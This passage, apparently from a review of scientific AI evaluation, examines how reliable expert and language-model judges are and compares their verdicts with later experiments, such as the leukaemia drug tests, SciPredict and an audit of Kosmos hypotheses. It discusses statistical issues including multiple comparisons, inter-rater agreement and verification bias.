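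A small set can also detect large differences. Ten wins out of 11 is good evidence that one system is better on questions like those, if the organisers fixed the questions and the comparison in advance. The evidence is weaker if they tried five criteria and reported the one with 10 wins. If two systems are equally good, the chance that one of them wins at least 10 of the 11 questions is 1.2% on a single criterion, but about 6% on at least one of five independent criteria.

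The same problem arises when reviewers notice an unexpected pattern and then measure it in the same answers that suggested it. Suppose an immunologist reads 20 answers and sees that the three worst all concern Th17 cells. With enough topics, some topic will look bad by chance. To test the suspicion, the immunologist needs new questions about Th17 cells and comparable ones about other T cells. Twenty of each would probably be enough if the model got 90% of one group right and 40% of the other, but not if the rates were 80% and 70%.

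## Using language models in place of expert judges

Many evaluations need more verdicts than experts have time to give. LifeSciBench's rubrics contain 19,020 criteria, so grading one answer per task from each of five models takes about 95,000 verdicts. Its developers used an automated grader for these. Expert verdicts can also go out of date, as the cuprate study's did. Zhao and colleagues note that most science benchmarks with expert verdicts stay small and soon become outdated. A model judge is a language model that scores or compares answers in place of a human reviewer, and it can grade a new system's answers as soon as the system produces them.

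### How evaluators check a model judge

Researchers usually check a language model judge by giving it answers that experts have already assessed, without showing it their verdicts, and measuring how often it agrees with them. The result means little unless we also know how often experts agree with one another. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) measured both. One of its judges, GPT-4.1, decided whether a formula that a model had produced from memory matched the published one. Five experts labelled a sample of the same cases without seeing the judge's label or the model's name. The judge agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with each other.

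A model judge's agreement with experts can be fairly compared with the experts' agreement with each other only if both are measured the same way, and often they aren't. In *IdeaScientist* (2026), two experts scored 50 research proposals, and their scores had a correlation of 0.56. The three best model judges had correlations of 0.51 to 0.59 with the average of the two experts' scores, which the paper takes as a sign that the models are a reasonable substitute. But that average is less noisy than either expert's scores alone. A third expert of similar quality should have a correlation of about 0.63 with it, so the model judges probably did slightly worse than another expert would have.

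### SciArena-Eval

Zhao and colleagues used data from their voting site to build SciArena-Eval, a test for language model judges. They drew 500 votes from each of four disciplines, 2,000 in total, and left out ties. The judge sees a question and two answers and must pick the one the researcher preferred, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Judge | Developer | Agreement with researchers' votes |
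|---|---|---|
| o3 | OpenAI | 65.1% |
| o4-mini | OpenAI | 64.8% |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning) | OpenAI | 63.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 61.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 61.2% |
| GPT-5 (medium reasoning) | OpenAI | 60.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (preview) | Google | 60.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 59.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 57.5% |

These models are all from 2025, so the figures are weak evidence of how well current models would do. Each figure has a margin of error of about 2 percentage points, which is too wide to separate the top two models.

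Some of the judges' apparent errors must be mistaken votes by the researchers, who agreed with one another on 82% of pairs. Two people would agree that often if each independently picked the better answer 90% of the time (0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82). On that assumption, a perfect judge would match 90% of the votes, and o3's 65.1% would mean it picked the better answer about 69% of the time. Noisy votes therefore explain only a small part of the gap.

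### Judging ideas instead of answers

Bao and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini Deep Research, which searches the web, rate the same ideas as the scientists in their survey, using the same rubric. No model's ratings had a correlation above 0.35 with the scientists' on any criterion, so they accounted for at most about 12% of the variation in the scientists' ratings. Telling a model about the scientist's own ideas usually helped a little.

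The judges also gave almost every idea a 6 or 7 on the nine-point scale, so their scores were no use for choosing between ideas. When the team encouraged them to use extreme scores, the standard deviation of their ratings rose by only 0.33.

The team then turned the ratings into pairs of ideas and tested whether each judge could pick the one the scientist had rated higher. They also trained a small open model, Qwen3-14B, on the scientists' ratings, using a version of the Bradley–Terry model that accounts for the size of the gap between two ratings.

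| Judge | Novelty | Feasibility | Probability of being true |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Scored each idea separately* | | | |
| o4-mini Deep Research | 43% | 41% | 55% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41% | 40% | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 36% | 43% |
| *Compared the two ideas directly* | | | |
| o4-mini Deep Research | 61% | 59% | 61% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 55% | 56% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53% | 58% | 60% |
| *Trained on scientists' ratings* | | | |
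| Qwen3-14B, biology ideas only | 69% | 62% | 67% |

Some of the figures are below 50%, probably because a judge that gives both ideas the same score picks no winner. Direct comparison avoids this problem, but the judges' choices were unstable when the team reworded the question without changing its meaning.

Bao and colleagues write that their trained model exceeds the 61% agreement they found between peer reviewers and that existing automated judges do not. The second claim is slightly too strong, since o4-mini Deep Research reached about 61% on two of the three criteria when it compared ideas directly. The trained model scored 3 to 8 points higher, but the two were not tested on exactly the same pairs. Training helped less where ratings were scarce. A version trained only on chemistry ratings got 48% on feasibility, no better than guessing.

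### Predicting taste and detecting truth

The 67% in the last column measures how well the trained model predicted which of two ideas a biologist thought more likely to be true. Nobody had tested the ideas, so the figure does not show how often the model picked the true one.

A model trained on experts' ratings also learns the mistakes most of them share. One trained on cancer biologists' ratings in 2016 would probably have rated highly the idea that tumour cells depend on MELK. It may also pick up scientists' preference for ideas like their own. But training on ratings from thousands of scientists should average out individual quirks, so such a model could in principle be a better guide than any one of them.

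Another result suggests that what a model learns from expert ratings is specific to the quality being rated. A model trained on novelty ratings alone got 64% of biology pairs right on novelty but only 45% on feasibility. Biologists presumably tend to see unusual ideas as harder to carry out. Using this model to choose experiments would steer a laboratory slightly towards those its own staff considered less practical.

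### Labelling the steps of an investigation

Model judges have done much better at describing reasoning than at rating it. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) examined whether AI agents working on scientific problems, such as identifying the metal ions in a simulated solution, tested their hypotheses and revised them when the evidence went against them.

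Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from September 2025, read the agents' traces and labelled the parts that stated a hypothesis, ran a test, reported evidence or drew a conclusion. It then linked related parts, such as a test and the hypothesis it addressed. It had to support each label with a quotation and was instructed not to "judge or correct the content". Two experts revised the instructions using 50 traces until they were satisfied with the labels.

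Three experts then reviewed the labels and links on 25 traces. They agreed with the model 95.7% of the time, up from 89.3% before the revisions, and with one another 92.6% of the time. Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that the model performs within the range of human experts.

That is probably right for this task, but the comparison is weaker than it looks. The experts marked the model's labels as correct or incorrect instead of labelling the traces themselves, so 95.7% is essentially the share of labels they accepted. If each expert rejects a few labels, mostly different ones, the experts will disagree with one another more often than with the model. Cohen's kappa between the experts was only 0.067, so they hardly agreed on which labels were wrong. One expert rejected 12.9% of the links and another 0.2%.

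The team prefers an adjusted kappa, called PABAK, which came to 0.853. With two possible verdicts, PABAK is twice the raw agreement minus one, so it adds no information to the 92.6%. The study shows that experts who looked for bad labels found few, but not that they would have chosen the same labels themselves.

### Why merit is harder to judge

In the labelling task, the text contained everything the judge needed, and the instructions defined each label closely. For instance, any output from a tool counted as evidence. Deciding whether a hypothesis is original or likely to be true, however, takes knowledge of what other scientists have tried, and no rubric can list all of that.

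*Into the Unknown* (2026) compared expert reviews of AI agents' research on open problems with the verdicts of an automated judge that used detailed rubrics. The judge matched all 41 expert verdicts on whether the work had followed the direction it was given. The rubrics covered 94% of the major weaknesses that experts raised, and the judge agreed with the expert on 83% of those. For scientific quality and impact, the rubrics covered 75% of the experts' points, and the judge agreed on 64% of those. Combining these rates, the judge reproduced about 78% of the experts' points about major weaknesses but only 48% of their points about merit. The rubrics missed more on papers that experts had commented on at greater length.

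Novelty may be even harder for language models to judge. In *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026) reconstructed the research questions behind recent computer science papers. They gave GPT-5.5 the earlier work that each paper built on and had it propose five questions. Two experts and two model judges then decided, for 50 cases, whether the paper's question or GPT-5.5's best one was less obvious.

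| Reviewer | Preferred GPT-5.5's question | Preferred the authors' question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 7 | 39 | 4 |
| Expert 2 | 19 | 28 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41 | 4 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 26 | 9 | 15 |

The experts agreed with each other in 60% of cases and with the judges in only 22% to 40%. The design may exaggerate the gap, because GPT-5.5 had five attempts and the judges' verdicts were based on the attempt they scored highest. The experts may also have recognised some of the published work. Even so, the judges were fairly recent models, and they tended to favour the opposite side from both experts.

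The experts complained that GPT-5.5's questions were narrow and stayed too close to the papers it had read. When Sinhahajari and colleagues asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to rate this specifically, its scores matched the complaint. On a scale from 0 to 3, where a lower score means less dependence on a single source, the authors' questions averaged 0.47 and GPT-5.5's averaged 1.35. Gemini could detect the fault but apparently gave it little weight when asked about novelty in general.

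### The choice of judge

In *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts*, Deka and Singh (2026) had two language models, GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, check 100 model outputs about medical and public health claims. Each output contained evidence and a verdict on a claim, such as "supported" or "contradicted". Two master's students in biotechnology checked the same outputs, and Deka and Singh compared the two models' judgments with the students' wherever the students agreed with each other.

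One judge matched the students 86% of the time (kappa 0.65) on whether the verdict was correct, and the other matched them 20% of the time (kappa 0.11). The paper calls the judges L1 and L2 but doesn't say which is which. Reviewers could answer "uncertain", so the second judge may have used that option for verdicts the students called wrong. A team that tried only one judge would not have seen how much agreement depended on the choice of judge. Both judges matched the students 85% of the time on whether the evidence was useful.

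The students' verdicts are not a reliable standard either. The students agreed on only 69% of them (kappa 0.27), in a sample that deliberately included many difficult cases. Deka and Singh use the judges' scores to check how much the results depend on the reviewer, not to settle disagreements between the students.

Judges can also differ mainly in how generously they score. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026), three judge models from 2025 scored 73 claims from 1 to 5. GPT-5 gave exactly the same score as a human annotator on 56% of them, close to the 58% for a second annotator. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched on 27% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 19%. Sonnet's average score for the worst of the three systems tested (2.88) was higher than the annotator's average for the best (2.71). Yet all the judges ranked the systems in the same order. Any of them would have worked for ranking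 these three systems, but a pass mark of 2.8 would have passed all three on Sonnet's scores and none on the annotator's.

Judges are generally more reliable on averages than on single answers. Kuroki and colleagues compared their judge's scores for chemical predictions with those of two researchers. The correlations were 0.59 and 0.72 for individual attempts but 0.86 and 0.92 for each model's average score. The correlation between the two researchers also rose, from 0.65 to 0.94. Averaging would not remove a consistent preference like the one for GPT-5.5's research questions.

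### Newer judges

Most of the weak results above come from models released in 2025. Newer judges may well be better, but the few tests of them have had mixed results. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), GPT-5.6-Sol agreed with graduate students on 90% to 93% of decisions about whether an answer had recalled a particular fact, a task close to checking against an answer key.

*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) gave model judges the same pairs of answers to doctors' questions that clinical specialists had received, without telling the models which system wrote each answer. The model judges generally agreed with the specialists about the best system but not about the order of the rest. The average correlation was 0.47 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.27 for Claude Opus 4.8. The model judges also tended to report more lopsided wins than the specialists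 did.

*Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) used Claude Opus 5.5, the most recent judge in these studies, to grade AI agents' data analyses. The model's scores had a correlation of 0.91 with those of GPT-5.6-Sol, but this does not show that either model agrees with experts, since models can agree with one another and still differ from specialists. In the microbial oncogenesis study, the four models' appraisals of the 24 papers resembled one another more than the experts' appraisals did, although two of the models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, differed noticeably from the experts.

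## Comparing expert verdicts with later experiments

Checking a model judge against experts is useful only if the experts' verdicts predict what experiments will show, and few studies have tested this. Stanford HAI counts only a handful of multi-agent AI systems whose results real experiments have confirmed. Its examples include new proteins, cancer drug targets and porous crystals, but it gives a success rate for only one.

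### Co-Scientist's leukaemia candidates

Co-Scientist's narrow lead in an expert ranking could easily have been chance, but some of its proposals were also tested in the laboratory. In *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025) had it search a list of 2,300 approved drugs for ones that might also treat cancer. Oncologists reviewed its 30 top-ranked candidates for acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer, and favoured drugs that act on several of the processes behind relapse and resistance to treatment. The team tested five candidates, and three reduced the viability of leukaemia cells.

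The team then asked Co-Scientist for candidates with no earlier laboratory evidence against this leukaemia. Experts picked three from the new list, and one inhibited the cells. In a separate project on liver scarring, experts chose three of the system's proposed drug targets. Drugs against two of these targets reduced scarring in liver tissue grown in the laboratory.

The experts may have done worse on the novel leukaemia drugs because they had less published evidence, but the samples are far too small to tell. The 95% Wilson interval runs from 23% to 88% for three successes out of five, and from 6% to 79% for one out of three.

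### The candidates nobody tested

Even with larger numbers, these success rates could not show that the oncologists chose well, because the team did not test how many of the other 25 drugs would also have worked. The table shows three possibilities for that number.

| Drugs that would have worked among the 25 not chosen | Success rate among those 25 | Success rate among the five tested | Value of the experts' choice |
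|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8% | 60% | Much better than picking at random |
| 15 | 60% | 60% | No better than picking at random |
| 20 | 80% | 60% | Worse than picking at random |

Medical statisticians call this problem verification bias. If doctors biopsy only patients with a positive scan, they learn how often a positive scan is right but not how many tumours the scan misses.

Even if the team had tested five of the other drugs and none had worked, the difference between three out of five and none out of five could still be due to chance (p = 0.17 by Fisher's exact test). To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 60% and 30%, a study would need to test about 42 chosen and 42 unchosen drugs.

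The oncologists may also have thought some of the drugs they did not choose were promising. Co-Scientist had already ranked the 30 candidates above many others, so the three successes may be partly due to the system.

*Scientific hypothesis generation by large language models* (2025) reports a larger set of laboratory tests. GPT-4 proposed pairs of non-cancer drugs that might act together against breast cancer cells. Three of the first 12 pairs tested had higher synergy scores than the positive controls, which are treatments included for comparison because they should work. Given these results, GPT-4 proposed more pairs, and three of the four tested had positive synergy scores. The higher success rate in the second round may not reflect better proposals, because a positive score may be easier to reach than a score above the controls. Even if the two standards were the same, the difference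 could be chance (p = 0.12). Both figures are success rates for GPT-4's proposals, so they do not show whether experts could have picked out the good ones in advance.

### Cells in a dish and patients

Gottweis and colleagues caution that results in leukaemia cells do not guarantee clinical success, since a drug may not reach the cancer in sufficient amounts or may have harmful effects elsewhere in the body. One of the three successful drugs from the first list had already shown limited benefit in a clinical trial, in patients who had a particular mutation and had already had many treatments. Co-Scientist instead proposed using the drug as a first treatment, without testing patients for mutations.

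Results also vary between cell lines, which are populations of cells that laboratories keep growing for research. The successful drug from the novel list was much more potent against one leukaemia line than against a non-leukaemia line used as a control. But two of the four leukaemia lines were less sensitive to it than the control. The team also tested seven drug combinations in two leukaemia lines. Five were clearly synergistic in the first line and three in the second, but only two were clearly synergistic in both.

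A later experiment is a fair test of an expert's verdict only if it measures what the expert was asked to judge. An oncologist might reject a drug because it is unlikely to help patients, and could be right even if the drug kills leukaemia cells in a dish.

### SciPredict

Another way to test experts is to have them predict the results of experiments that other scientists have already run. Sehwag and colleagues at Scale AI did this with experts and models. They built their test, SciPredict, from papers that first appeared after 31 March 2025, to keep the results out of the models' training data, and switched off web search. Building the test took 7,380 hours of expert work and cost $336,000.

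Each of the 405 tasks contains a description of an experiment and a question about its result. About 40% are multiple-choice, 32% need a written answer, and 28% need a number within an accepted range. In one task, the experiment is an attempt to freeze and thaw the larvae of a marine worm, and the question is which protective chemical led to the highest survival. The correct option is that they all performed equally well.

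A separate group of experts, about three quarters of them with doctorates, made the human predictions. The published percentages are consistent with 39 experts and one human answer per question. If each question had only one human answer, the study cannot show how often two experts would have made the same prediction, or whether a panel would have done better than an individual.

Sehwag and colleagues report these accuracies for the experts and four of the 15 models:

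| | Biology | Chemistry | Physics | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 24.5% | 26.1% | 26.0% | 25.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 25.1% | 15.7% | 26.3% | 23.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.7% | 19.0% | 22.0% | 20.6% |
| Experts | 23.2% | 8.8% | 26.0% | 20.2% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 18.2% | 13.7% | 16.3% | 16.6% |

All of these scores are low. The multiple-choice questions have three or four options, so if each has one right answer, someone who guessed on those and left the rest blank would score 10% to 13%.

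Gemini 3 Pro answered about 20 more questions correctly than the experts did. Chemistry accounts for about 18 of these, and the experts got only about 9 of the 102 chemistry questions right. Some of the experts may have been answering outside their field. The team says it matched them to questions by specialism, but it lists zoology as a matching specialism for both organic chemistry and particle physics. Closer matching might have raised the experts' scores.

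Giving the models background facts that experts had selected raised their accuracy by about 3 percentage points on average. When the models wrote their own background notes first, their accuracy usually fell.

Experts and models differed most in calibration, which is how well a forecaster's confidence matches their accuracy. The experts' accuracy rose from about 5% to about 80% as they rated results more predictable, while the models' accuracy stayed at about 20% regardless of their predictability ratings or stated confidence.

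The experts' 80% accuracy applies to a minority of the questions. Their overall accuracy was 20%, so at most about a fifth of the questions can have received the top rating, and probably fewer did. An expert's confidence therefore helps identify the few predictable results, but for most of these questions even the experts needed the experiment.

The experts in SciPredict made their own predictions and did not judge a model's, so the study did not test expert review directly. Judging may be easier than predicting, because a chemist who could not have predicted a reaction's yield may still notice that a model's prediction breaks a basic rule.

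Exam results were also only a weak guide to how well models forecast. Across the 15 models, accuracy on SciPredict had a correlation of about 0.46 with accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam, the set of very difficult questions with disputed reference answers. With so few models, this correlation could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

Newer models may predict experimental results better. *Science Prediction Universe* (2026) tests GPT-6 Astra and other recent models on laboratory experiments in chemistry, materials science, biology and medicine. The results stay hidden until a model has given its final prediction. The models run inside coding agents, which can write and run programs, so the test is closer to how a laboratory might use them.

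### When experts agree and are wrong

Agreement among experts can be a misleading sign that their verdicts are reliable, though many evaluations treat it as one. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) shows this in web design. Companies often show two versions of a web page to different visitors and measure which works better. The study gave 15 specialists 50 pairs of pages from such tests and asked them to pick the winners.

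The specialists agreed with one another fairly well (average pairwise kappa 0.53), but they were right only 48.5% of the time, about the same as chance. A majority vote got 24 of the 50 right. By the study's calculation, the 15 specialists provided about as much information as 1.8 independent ones, because they shared ideas about what makes a good page.

The tests seem to have come from a company's published case studies. If the company preferred to publish surprising results, the specialists' usual accuracy may be higher than this. Even so, the study shows that specialists can agree with one another and still be wrong, which data on agreement alone would not reveal.

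In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026), human forecasters and GPT-4o received the same evidence about 100 advances in AI research and predicted whether, how and when each would happen. The human forecasters were more accurate on all three, but GPT-4o dates from 2024.

### An audit of three Kosmos hypotheses

When a new experiment is impossible, researchers can test a claim against existing data. Nusrat and Nusrat (2025), in *When AI Does Science*, did this for three radiation biology hypotheses from Kosmos. Scientists had marked about four in five of that system's statements as supported.

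Kosmos based each hypothesis on public measurements of gene activity. The auditors repeated its calculations, then ran them thousands of times with randomly chosen genes. The random results form a null model, which shows what to expect if the genes Kosmos named are not special. One hypothesis named two genes, so the audit covered four claims, with two measures used for the fourth.

| Claim | Result with Kosmos's genes | Random choices that did at least as well |
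|---|---|---|
| Five DNA repair genes predict how strongly cells activate p53, a protein that responds to DNA damage | Correlation of −0.40 in 4 cell lines | 75.6% |
| The gene OGT predicts how far radiation reduces the activity of one group of genes | Correlation of 0.23 in 16 cell lines | 34.1% |
| The gene CDO1 predicts how far radiation increases the activity of another group | Correlation of 0.70 in 16 cell lines | 0.39% |
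| Twelve genes predict when prostate cancer returns after treatment | Concordance of 0.613 in 248 patients | 1.7% |
| The same twelve genes | Hazard ratio of 2.46 | 37.4% |

Nusrat and Nusrat conclude that Kosmos produced one well-supported discovery (CDO1), one uncertain result (the twelve genes) and one false result (the DNA repair genes). They also find no good support for OGT.

"False" is too strong a verdict on the claim about DNA repair genes. Four cell lines can be ranked in only 24 ways, and 18 of those give a correlation of at least 0.40 in either direction. Even a perfect correlation would occur by chance in 2 of the 24, or 8% of the time. The data do not support the claim, but four cell lines are too few to have strongly supported it even if it were true.

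The explanation sounds reasonable because p53 does respond to DNA damage, and Nusrat and Nusrat suspect that Kosmos built a convincing story around that known biology. An expert who judged only the mechanism might have approved the explanation without noticing that it rested on four cell lines.

The prostate cancer result shows most clearly what a null model adds. A hazard ratio of 2.46 means the risk of the cancer returning was about two and a half times as high for each one-point increase in the gene score. Although an ordinary statistical test gives a seemingly convincing p = 0.007, more than a third of the random sets of twelve genes had an effect at least as large, perhaps because many genes reflect how fast a tumour is growing.

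Kosmos's gene set did better on the other measure, concordance, which is the share of patient pairs that the score puts in the right order. Guessing would give 0.5. Only 1.7% of random gene sets did as well as Kosmos's. The paper's abstract states that the genes do not capture a prognostic signal, but its results section states that they capture a genuine one. The two measures may differ partly because a hazard ratio depends on how widely the scores vary between patients, and the paper does not describe putting the random scores on a common scale.

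The support for CDO1 is also weaker than it seems, because the audit used the same data as Kosmos. If Kosmos found CDO1 by searching those data for strong correlations, the audit would find a strong correlation too. Humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, and 0.39% of them is 78, so dozens of other genes might have done as well. A better test would use data Kosmos had not seen, as Nusrat and Nusrat acknowledge. They also note that such tests can confirm an association but not a cause.

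These audits are therefore better at exposing weak claims than at confirming strong ones. They are still worth doing before an expensive experiment, since they need only public data and a computer and can catch problems that an expert reading the explanation would miss.

### Ideas rated before and after someone tried them

The most direct comparison of expert ratings with later results comes from language-model research, not laboratory science. *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) used ideas that experts had rated in an earlier study. All were new ways of prompting language models, for example to reduce social bias or to make a model express uncertainty. People had written some of the ideas, and an AI agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written the others.

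The team recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each an idea on a topic the researcher had chosen. The researchers carried out 19 human ideas and 24 AI ideas, spending an average of 103 hours on each. They could adjust details of the experiments but not the main method. Each wrote a short paper, and 58 expert reviewers scored the papers without knowing whether a person or a model had come up with the idea.

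The table shows the average scores on a scale from 1 to 10.

| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas scored significantly higher than the human ideas on all four measures before anyone tried them. Afterwards they scored lower on all four, though these differences could have been due to chance when each idea was counted once. The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores. Evaluators who had stopped at the first ratings would have concluded that the AI had the better ideas.

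The reviewers' comments help explain the change. Before the experiments, reviewers often assumed that a method would work. One wrote that an idea would make a solid paper if the experiments succeeded, but that success was hard to predict. Afterwards, reviewers could see that some methods barely improved on simpler ones. They also noticed missing comparisons and methods that needed a lot of computing power, which the first reviewers had rarely mentioned.

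Changes to the plans explain only a little of the drop. In six AI ideas, the researchers replaced studies with human raters with automatic scoring to save time and money. Leaving those six out did not change the conclusions.

This study avoids the verification bias in the leukaemia work because the team chose ideas at random, so ideas that experts had rated poorly were as likely to be tried as those they had rated highly. The correlation between ratings before and after the trials was weak for most measures and moderately negative for the excitement of AI ideas. With only 43 ideas, a correlation is uncertain by about 0.3 in either direction, so early ratings may have some predictive value that the study was too small to detect.

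The later scores are still expert opinions, though reviewers could now base them on results. The findings also may not carry over to laboratory science. A biologist judging a drug can draw on decades of evidence about related drugs, whereas a reviewer judging a new prompting method has a much shorter history to draw on.

No laboratory study published in 2026 appears to have tested both model answers that experts approved and ones they rejected. Cost is one likely reason. Stanford HAI notes that scientists are unlikely to pay to test AI-generated hypotheses unless they have good reason to expect a finding, and an expert's rejection is a reason not to expect one.
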